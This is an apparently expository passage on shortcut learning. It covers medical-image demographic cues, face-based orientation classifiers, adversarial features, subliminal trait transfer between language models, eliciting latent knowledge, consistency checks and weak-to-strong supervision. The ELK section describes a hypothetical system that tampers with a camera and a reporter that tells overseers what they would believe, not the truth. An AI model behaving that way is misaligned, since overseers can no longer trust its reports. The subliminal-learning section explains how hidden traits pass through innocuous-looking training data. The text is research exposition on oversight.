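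Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds of method for closing the gaps. Some gave extra weight to the group on which the model did worst. Others were adversarial, with a second network trained to recover the patient's race, sex or age from the main network's features while the main network was trained to prevent this. For enlarged hearts, the miss rates of ordinary models differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both kinds of method could close this gap with little loss of AUC, as long as the test patients came from the same hospital as the training data.

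The team then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as consistently. For five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and for three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford missed illness almost equally often in men and women there. When the team tested it in Boston, its error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and only 0.8 points higher for men, so it missed illness more often in women, by 3.2 points.

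A developer who has data from only one hospital therefore can't choose the fairest model by comparing gaps there. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the weakest encoding gave smaller gaps at new hospitals on average, and that adversarial training did best among the methods. They report p-values as small as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons. A test on the 42 settings they averaged could not produce a p-value that small, so the p-values probably come from the 1,000 random resamples the team drew from those settings and are little help in judging how reliable the advantage is. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients.

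### Finding the shortcut in the image

If developers knew which part of an X-ray revealed an attribute such as sex, they could cover it up. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called OSCAR for looking for that part without anyone having to recognise the cue. It uses three models: the one under investigation, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. The software makes saliency maps for all three, divides the images into regions, and ranks the regions by their average importance to each model.

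Two models may rank regions alike simply because both rely on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which is the agreement that remains after accounting for the balanced model. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, $T$ for the model under investigation, $S$ for the sex model and $B$ for the balanced one,

$$r_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

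Suppose $T$ and $S$ each have a correlation of 0.5 with $B$. If the correlation between $T$ and $S$ is 0.25, their partial correlation is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all of their agreement. If the correlation between $T$ and $S$ is 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.73, and the shortcut is probably in the regions that contribute most to it.

Achara and colleagues tested this on Stanford X-rays in which they had made sex an almost perfect clue to the presence of fluid. Women accounted for 4,975 of the 5,000 training images with fluid, and men for 4,975 of the 5,000 without it. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the team made the training data more balanced. The team infers that the cue for sex is spread across the chest, possibly through the shadow of breast tissue.

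The same experiment gives mixed support to the claim that a model's encoding of an attribute is a poor sign that the model uses it. For one design, a new final layer recovered sex about as well from the biased model (AUC 0.92) as from the balanced one (0.91). For the other, it did clearly better with the biased model (0.88 against 0.76). Like saliency maps in general, OSCAR shows where a cue is but not what it is. The team describes its results as evidence of alignment, not proof of a shortcut.

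When the cue is spread across the whole image, developers can try changing the image instead. Besides cropping and masking X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen tested a standard filter that evens out local contrast. They also measured the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups. These are the results at Stanford, for models trained in Boston:

| Preparation of the image | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Gap in diagnosis between groups |
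|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Even out contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Black out everything but the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race but didn't narrow the gap, while evening out the contrast removed none and narrowed it slightly. The team recommends cropping, which narrowed the gap most. But the differences between the gaps are small, the article gives no margins of error for them, and cropping slightly widened the gap in Boston. *Drop the shortcuts* reports better results from randomly altering the training images, which made models fairer and less able to detect race. Sutariya and Petersen had already trained all their models with some random alteration, which may be why further changes had so little effect.

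### Should developers remove the attribute?

The argument for removing demographic information from a model is strongest for patients who are unusual for their group. A model that associates breast cancer with women is more likely to miss it in a man, and one that associates melanoma with light skin is more likely to miss it in someone with dark skin. Brown and colleagues make this point. They add that using an attribute is likely to be a shortcut if the attribute has no known link to the disease or is a social construct, and they treat race this way. Results from new hospitals also favour removal, because the models that encoded the least demographic information were on average the fairest there.

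Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, and age affects the risk of most diseases, so a model that discards them loses information that a doctor would use. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases a model's reliance on the attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect. But nobody knows that effect precisely for most diseases. Race may affect risk through poverty or access to care, which differ between places and change over time.

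When a disease is more common in one group, equal error rates also make a warning less reliable for the other group. Using the Boston rates for fluid again, suppose that a model detects 80% of cases and raises false alarms for 20% of other patients in both groups. Fluid would then be present in 60% of the White patients it flags and 43% of the Black patients. No adjustment can equalise the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of flagged patients who have fluid unless the model is perfect. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in practice, as their fairer models for "no finding" had larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

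Removing information about a patient's race, sex or age makes a model less accurate for some diagnoses but not others. In Brown's experiments, discarding age made the detection of fluid slightly fairer but less accurate. For enlarged hearts, some networks that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate, so there was no reason to keep that information. A practical rule might be to remove the attribute wherever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy.

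The rule fails if the labels are biased. Suppose radiologists overlook fluid more often in Black patients. A model that uses race to predict fewer cases for them will match the radiologists' labels better, so removing race will seem to make the model less accurate when it actually makes it more accurate. Only a label that does not come from the radiologist can reveal the error, such as the pain that patients reported in the knee study or an illness that appears later.

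Methods meant to delete an attribute from a model's features can also leave traces of it, as *SHORTKIT-ML* notes.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, which can equalise the share of sick patients missed. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* lists several problems with this. The hospital must know each patient's group, and people describe their own race inconsistently. Combining groups, as in young Hispanic women on Medicaid, multiplies the number of cut-offs, and many combinations have too few patients to set one reliably. Equalising the rate of false alarms as well can require making the model deliberately worse for one group.

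The odds formula allows a compromise for age and sex. A model could report only $L$, the evidence in the image, and the hospital could combine it with disease rates among its own patients, using the age and sex already on record. The adjustment would be visible, and the hospital could correct it when its patients changed. This would not resolve the dispute about race, because a hospital that entered separate rates for Black and White patients would be openly making the same choice that worries critics when a model makes it unnoticed.

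## Hidden cues in faces, object photographs and language-model text

Networks also find patterns that people miss in ordinary photographs and text. Working out what these patterns are is just as hard, and researchers have drawn equally bold conclusions from them.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), Wang and Kosinski claimed that software can tell gay from straight people by their faces. They used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. The face-recognition software VGG Face turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to predict sexual orientation from that list. The classifier and human judges were shown pairs of people of the same sex, one gay and one straight, and the table gives the share of pairs in which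 they correctly identified which was which. For the classifier, this share is the AUC.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| Classifier, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five photographs of each person | 91% | 83% |

The judges did better than chance, at least when judging men, so the cue is partly visible. The classifier is less useful for identifying individuals than its AUC of 0.81 might suggest. If its scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, one possible cut-off would correctly flag 73% of gay men and wrongly flag 27% of straight men. In a population where 6% of men are gay, only about 15% of the men it flags would be gay.

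Wang and Kosinski argued that the difference is in the shape of the face. On average, the gay men in their photographs seemed to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, and the lesbians had the opposite pattern. They explained this with the prenatal hormone theory, which traces homosexuality to unusual levels of male hormones in the womb. The Conversation quotes them as finding "strong support" for the theory. But people on a dating site choose their own clothes, glasses, expression and camera angle.

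Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, tested that alternative without using any photographs. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore glasses or had a beard, and then predicted orientation from the answers. These are the results for pairs of women:

| Information about each woman | Pairs judged correctly |
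|---|---|
| Height | 51% |
| Whether she wears eyeshadow | 63% |
| Eyeshadow and six more questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work | 70% |
| One photograph (Wang and Kosinski's classifier) | 71% |

By the formula for a yes-or-no trait, 63% means that the shares of straight women and lesbians who wear eyeshadow differ by about 26 percentage points. A real bodily difference can predict very little. In the survey, 2% of lesbians were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5% of straight women, but a rule based on that cutoff alone would judge fewer than 51% of pairs correctly.

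As with the illnesses in the heart-ultrasound study, this shows only that grooming and habits could explain the classifier's score for women. The essay gives no equivalent figure for men, where the classifier did better, and instead presents evidence against the hormone explanation. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men have fainter beards because of low hormone exposure before birth. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay and bisexual men of that age to have a beard or moustache, but there was no difference among men in their forties, which fits fashion better than hormones. They had also linked straight men's darker skin to testosterone, but straight men under 31 were 39% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain the difference.

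The reply on face shape is weaker. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above. They infer this from how visible the nostrils are in averaged faces, not from measured camera angles. They do show that the software is sensitive to pose. Another researcher trained a classifier on the output of VGG Face, and it correctly identified which faces were turned to the right in all 576 test images.

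Wang and Kosinski pointed out that their classifier also worked on Facebook pictures of openly gay men. This is a form of external validation, but people choose their Facebook pictures too, so the new data had the same confounder. In an earlier study, people judged men's orientation from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy. When the researchers used pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52%.

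The same objection limits what later replications can settle. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* lists two by teams that collected their own data, *A Replication Study* (2019) and a 2022 journal article. Successful replications make it unlikely that the first result was peculiar to one website. But if people also took and posted the new photographs themselves, a classifier can succeed by the same shortcut. A better test would use photographs that one photographer took of everybody from the same position, with nobody wearing make-up or glasses. Several studies found that human judges do no better than chance on pictures taken under such conditions. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) criticises this whole line of research for removing the social context from something inherently social.

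Whether the cue is bone structure or eyeshadow matters a great deal for the hormone theory, but much less for someone whose photograph reveals their orientation to a hostile government. Grooming is easier to change than bone structure, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

People can name the candidate cues in dating photographs and the grooming they noticed in the generated mug shots, but research on adversarial examples deals with patterns that have no names. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, a network that had correctly recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued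 that networks make such errors because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a malfunction.

Their definitions treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho>0$$

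It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a change too small to see can make it predict the wrong label. The outline of a dog's ears is probably robust, because faint changes to the pixels don't remove it.

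To find out whether non-robust features are enough to recognise objects, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn nothing else of use. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a first network in the ordinary way.
2. They took a training image, say of a dog, and chose a different class, say "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the first network classified the image as a cat.
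4. They put the altered image into a new training set with the label "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
5. They trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, became a "cat". The table gives the second network's accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and from a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection.

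| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the stronger evidence, although its figures are lower. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in the training images points to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned only from visible features would call every dog in the test a cat and get almost everything wrong. The second network still classified 43.7% of the images correctly, so it must often have followed the invisible pattern over the visible one. In the random version, visible features remain slightly useful because the alterations can slightly change them too. Gabriel Goh examined this leak and found that it could account for only a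 small amount of accuracy.

The result also helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make altered images, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, which suggests that they and the first network rely on similar patterns.

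Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks and from which a second network can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but claim that useful invisible patterns also exist and that networks use them.

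Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the first network had learned from correct labels and then supplied the labels for the altered images, so the second network was partly copying the first. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information from the first network to the second. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show what those features correspond to in the world.

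### Whether a pattern that generalises is real

The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up that question in 2020. Researchers had tended to treat the invisible patterns as either noise or genuine properties of the data, but he argued that some may be artefacts, which are neither. He uses the word for a systematic, reproducible pattern that an instrument produces as it interacts with the world. The instrument here includes the network's own processing, so his term is broader than "acquisition artefact".

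His examples come from sciences that learned to handle artefacts long ago. The pitch of a train's horn falls as the train passes, even though the horn itself doesn't change, as a naive listener might think. Once physicists understood this Doppler effect, forecasters could use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching. In the Gibbs phenomenon, engineers build up a signal with a sudden jump by adding smooth waves, and the total overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help to locate each beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage would be a dangerous mistake.

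An artefact can be highly predictive, and whether it is useful or harmful depends on the purpose. Buckner therefore recommends working out where each kind of pattern comes from before deciding whether to rely on it. He does not want researchers to discard patterns merely because people cannot perceive them. Some birds, for example, see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most humans.

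He relates the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support the two descriptions equally well. Yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Past success alone cannot show which of two patterns will continue, so we need something else to choose between them, such as an understanding of why emeralds are green.

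I don't think generalisation is enough to make a feature real, and the example of the two clinics shows why. Suppose the first network detects only the camera. The software would make it call a woman "male" by adding a faint trace of the first clinic's camera to her photograph. A second network trained on such photographs, with their wrong labels, would learn that this trace goes with "male". On ordinary photographs from the two clinics, it would reach the same AUC of 0.80 as the first. The camera cue would pass Ilyas and colleagues' test, although it has nothing to do with the eye.

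Their test images came from the same collections as their training images, so the test was not external validation. They would need images from another source to show that the pattern belongs to cats and not to the way people photographed cats for that collection. Buckner also suggests triangulation, which means checking whether many different methods find the same feature in the same data. This can expose a quirk of one network design, but not a pattern caused by the camera, because every design would find that pattern.

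*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of the invisible patterns are entangled with things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, which a network can respond to in a form too faint for a person. If so, the patterns should also appear in new image collections, since the cats and dogs there have the same features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter standard. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone, not just the right labels for one task.

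### A preference that passes through number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait to a second model through text that has no apparent connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. As in the experiment with mislabelled images, the second model learns something from data the first one produced that people cannot see when they inspect it.

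Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and largely followed it in their own experiments. The first model, the teacher, receives a hidden instruction, for example to love cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Researchers then fine-tune (further train) the second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without ever giving it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student questions such as which animal is its favourite, in some cases it answers "cat" much more often than before.

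The original explanation depends on the teacher and the student being copies of the same model. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let both start from the same parameters, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the square of this difference, the step is proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The product of the step with the teacher's change is

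$$\Delta\cdot\left(J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also move it towards what the teacher says about cats. The argument guarantees only the direction of a small step, not that the trait will become noticeable. If the two models start from different parameters, the difference between their outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the argument fails.

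### When the transfer fails

Cloud's team did not find the effect between independently initialised models, which is what the theory would predict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in either direction between two families of chat model, Qwen and OLMo. A Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. An OLMo student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named dogs in 13.2% of its answers, compared with 11.9% before training.

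Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for much weaker effects. They used small models whose developers had varied the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They trained many students under many settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

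| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

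Across architectures, 774 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but at a small fraction of its usual size. The medians include only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect is even smaller. Gains of one or two points are about what the Qwen and OLMo experiment found for dogs, so the two studies may not conflict.

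The method of fine-tuning matters too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original parameters $W_0$ alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues varied the rank for Qwen students whose teacher had a preference for wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The first column gives results for students trained and tested with the standard Qwen system prompt, a short opening instruction. The second gives results for the same students tested without it.

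| LoRA rank | Same prompt in testing | No prompt in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

At rank 512 the figure with the prompt was back to 10.3%, and the effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the parameters. Leaving out the two-sentence prompt removed nearly all of the effect at any rank. They then switched the correction on only while the student processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and this restored most of the effect. The student had apparently learned to shift its behaviour whenever that word appeared, because the word had appeared throughout its training on numbers.

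Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is a little too strong, since Tang and colleagues obtained the effect in a small model while training all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) offer a broader account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found that the effect is typically absent when all parameters can change freely, and that LoRA or an explicit penalty on the size of the changes can produce it strongly. They suggest that these restraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to imitate its numbers. More training data also strengthened the effect.

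### What the numbers carry

Researchers have partly identified the cue in the number sequences. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that tokens (words or pieces of words) are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. A teacher that favours owls would then write some numbers slightly more often. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small set of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those positions during training mostly removed the effect.

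Tang and colleagues tested the simplest cue, how often each number occurs. They tallied the first number in each of 10,000 answers from the biased teacher. They then took sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those tallies, so order and context carried no information. Pythia students trained on these sequences still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, and OLMo students showed 5% to 36%. Earlier work on chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

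Part of the cue is therefore a simple count, like the counts of grey shades in an X-ray. Nobody would notice it while reading the sequences, but a short program could tabulate it. Even a person who knew which numbers were more common could not tell from them that the teacher likes owls, because the connection between those numbers and owls exists only in the parameters of certain models. By contrast, any network that trains on the photographs can pick up a camera trace.

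Filtering the text may not help at all when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its words, a common way to train small models from large ones. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied the probability of each possible next token. The student acquired the teacher's preference from only a few hundred distinct texts. When they removed 43 tokens for animal names from the calculation, the transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear.

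## Evaluating models that know more than their judges

Anyone with the patients' records can count how often a retinal model predicts sex correctly. Evaluators cannot do this when they know less than the model about the whole subject and have no list of correct answers. If such a model gives an unexpected answer, it may have made an error, followed a shortcut or found something the evaluators missed.

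Agreement with the judge is a misleading measure when the model knows more than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that is always right agrees with the judge 80% of the time, so it scores lower than a model that copies the judge and agrees 100% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's, disagrees with the judge on 23% of questions. The model is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, but the judge can't tell which ones.

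Answer keys can be wrong too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a collection of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch reported known errors in 2% of the problems and took 10% as a cautious estimate of the true rate. The change log of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, about 42% of the collection. Some model answers marked wrong may therefore have been right.

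Developers often use language models as judges, but then the judges' own accuracy has to be checked. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared candidate judges for an AI dental hygiene coach and concluded that the comparison could not show whether any of them was correct. The planned next step is to consult a human expert, who may also be wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that automated judges of political content matched the experts' consensus about as well as the experts matched one another. Expert agreement is a poor standard for whether a proof is valid, though it is a reasonable one for neutrality, since there is arguably no fact about neutrality beyond what careful people conclude.

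### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Software then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate as good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

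The network can predict that video only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report such facts. The tampering is easy to understand, unlike the cue in a retinal photograph, which may not have a name.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on scenes where they are sure of the answer, and must hope that it also answers honestly about the others. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

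- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor may keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching category.
- The *human simulator* ignores the rest of the predictor's information. It takes only the video and the actions and works out what a person who had seen them would conclude.

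The simulator and the translator give the same answers in every scene that people judge correctly, so their training error on those scenes is identical. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training scenes, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,950, so human mistakes favour the simulator.

The human simulator's shortcut is to report what a person would believe. That belief is a confounder because it matches the truth in every scene that people can judge. Holding out some of those scenes for testing would not expose the shortcut, just as testing on new patients from the same two clinics does not expose a model that has only learned to tell the clinics' cameras apart.

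Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is not obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or another kind of reporter. They reject a method as soon as someone can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This standard is stricter than is usual in engineering, but a reporter that fails only when people can't detect the tampering would give no sign of failing. They also don't want to rely on adding more cameras, since a sufficiently capable system might get around those too.

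*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that a gap between what models know and what they report has now been observed. It cites evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers have recovered information about truth from models' internal numbers without using labelled answers. This shows that the models encode the truth but, as with race in X-rays, not that they use it.

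One proposal is to tell the model during training how good each evaluator is, using evaluators of varying quality, and then in real use to ask for the answer that suits an ideal evaluator. This depends on extrapolation, because no evaluator in training is ideal. If they all have the same blind spot, the training data contain no information about what they miss.

### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. They look for a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between the true answers, and then check whether the answers of the model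 $f$ satisfy it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Some changes to a position, such as swapping the two players' pieces or playing the only legal move, cannot affect who should win. The table gives the share of positions where the rating still changed.

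| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the rest because it records the largest change across seven altered boards. Large failures were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, and playing its recommended move reduced that to 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

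Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI language models, both now long out of date, to forecast future events. These are the shares of questions with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
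| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because its measure inflates small differences. Bayes' rule requires $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$ to equal $P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, and the team measured violations as the square root of the difference between the two products. If one product is 0.20 and the other 0.25, the violation is $\sqrt{0.05}=0.22$, which counts as strong. For an event and its opposite, a violation counts as strong only if their probabilities add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%.

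Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut violations of the first check to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording check rose to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule to 68.6%. Improving a model on one check therefore does not reliably improve it on others, which matters because developers can test only a few.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant defendants bail based on their criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, it refused bail but then granted it when the team made the record worse. The right bail decision is hard to determine, but at least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong.

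Consistency checks would usually miss a confounder shared by the training and test data. A model that detects only the camera can give every photograph from the first clinic an 80% chance of "male" and a 20% chance of "female" without contradicting itself. To expose this, the check has to vary the camera, which requires someone to suspect the camera first. A human simulator would also pass as long as the beliefs it imitates are consistent.

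Correcting contradictions directly can even hide evidence of error. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a procedure that adjusts forecasts until they satisfy such checks. If a model gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, the procedure might change these to about 60% and 40%. It would leave forecasts of 70% and 30% unchanged, even if the event's true chance is 20%. Fluri and colleagues likewise note that errors may remain when their own method finds none.

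### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, used a small language model to stand in for the human judge and a much larger one for the model that knows more. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels, errors included. A copy of the large model trained on correct answers provided a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

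$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants, students recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

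A student can beat its supervisor only by rejecting wrong labels more readily than right ones. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, $r$ the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and $c$ the share of its wrong labels that the student copies. The student's accuracy is

$$s=w\,r+(1-w)(1-c)$$

With $w=0.70$, $r=0.90$ and $c=0.60$, the student's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75, which is higher than $w$ even though the student copies most of the mistakes. If it copied all of them, its accuracy would be 0.63.

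In the experiments, students copied some of the mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. The OpenAI team reduced the copying with an extra term in training that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse.

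Too much training undoes the gain, because with unlimited data the student would learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly. Stopping at the best moment, which the team identified using the correct answers, added 15 percentage points on the language tasks. A real judge wouldn't have those answers and would have to guess when to stop. In a related result for simple regression models, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that some resource, such as the number of examples the teacher labels, must be scarce enough that the student doesn't learn the teacher's errors but plentiful enough that it learns the real signal.

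Which of the supervisors' errors pass to the student depends on what the student can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) compares two cases where the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

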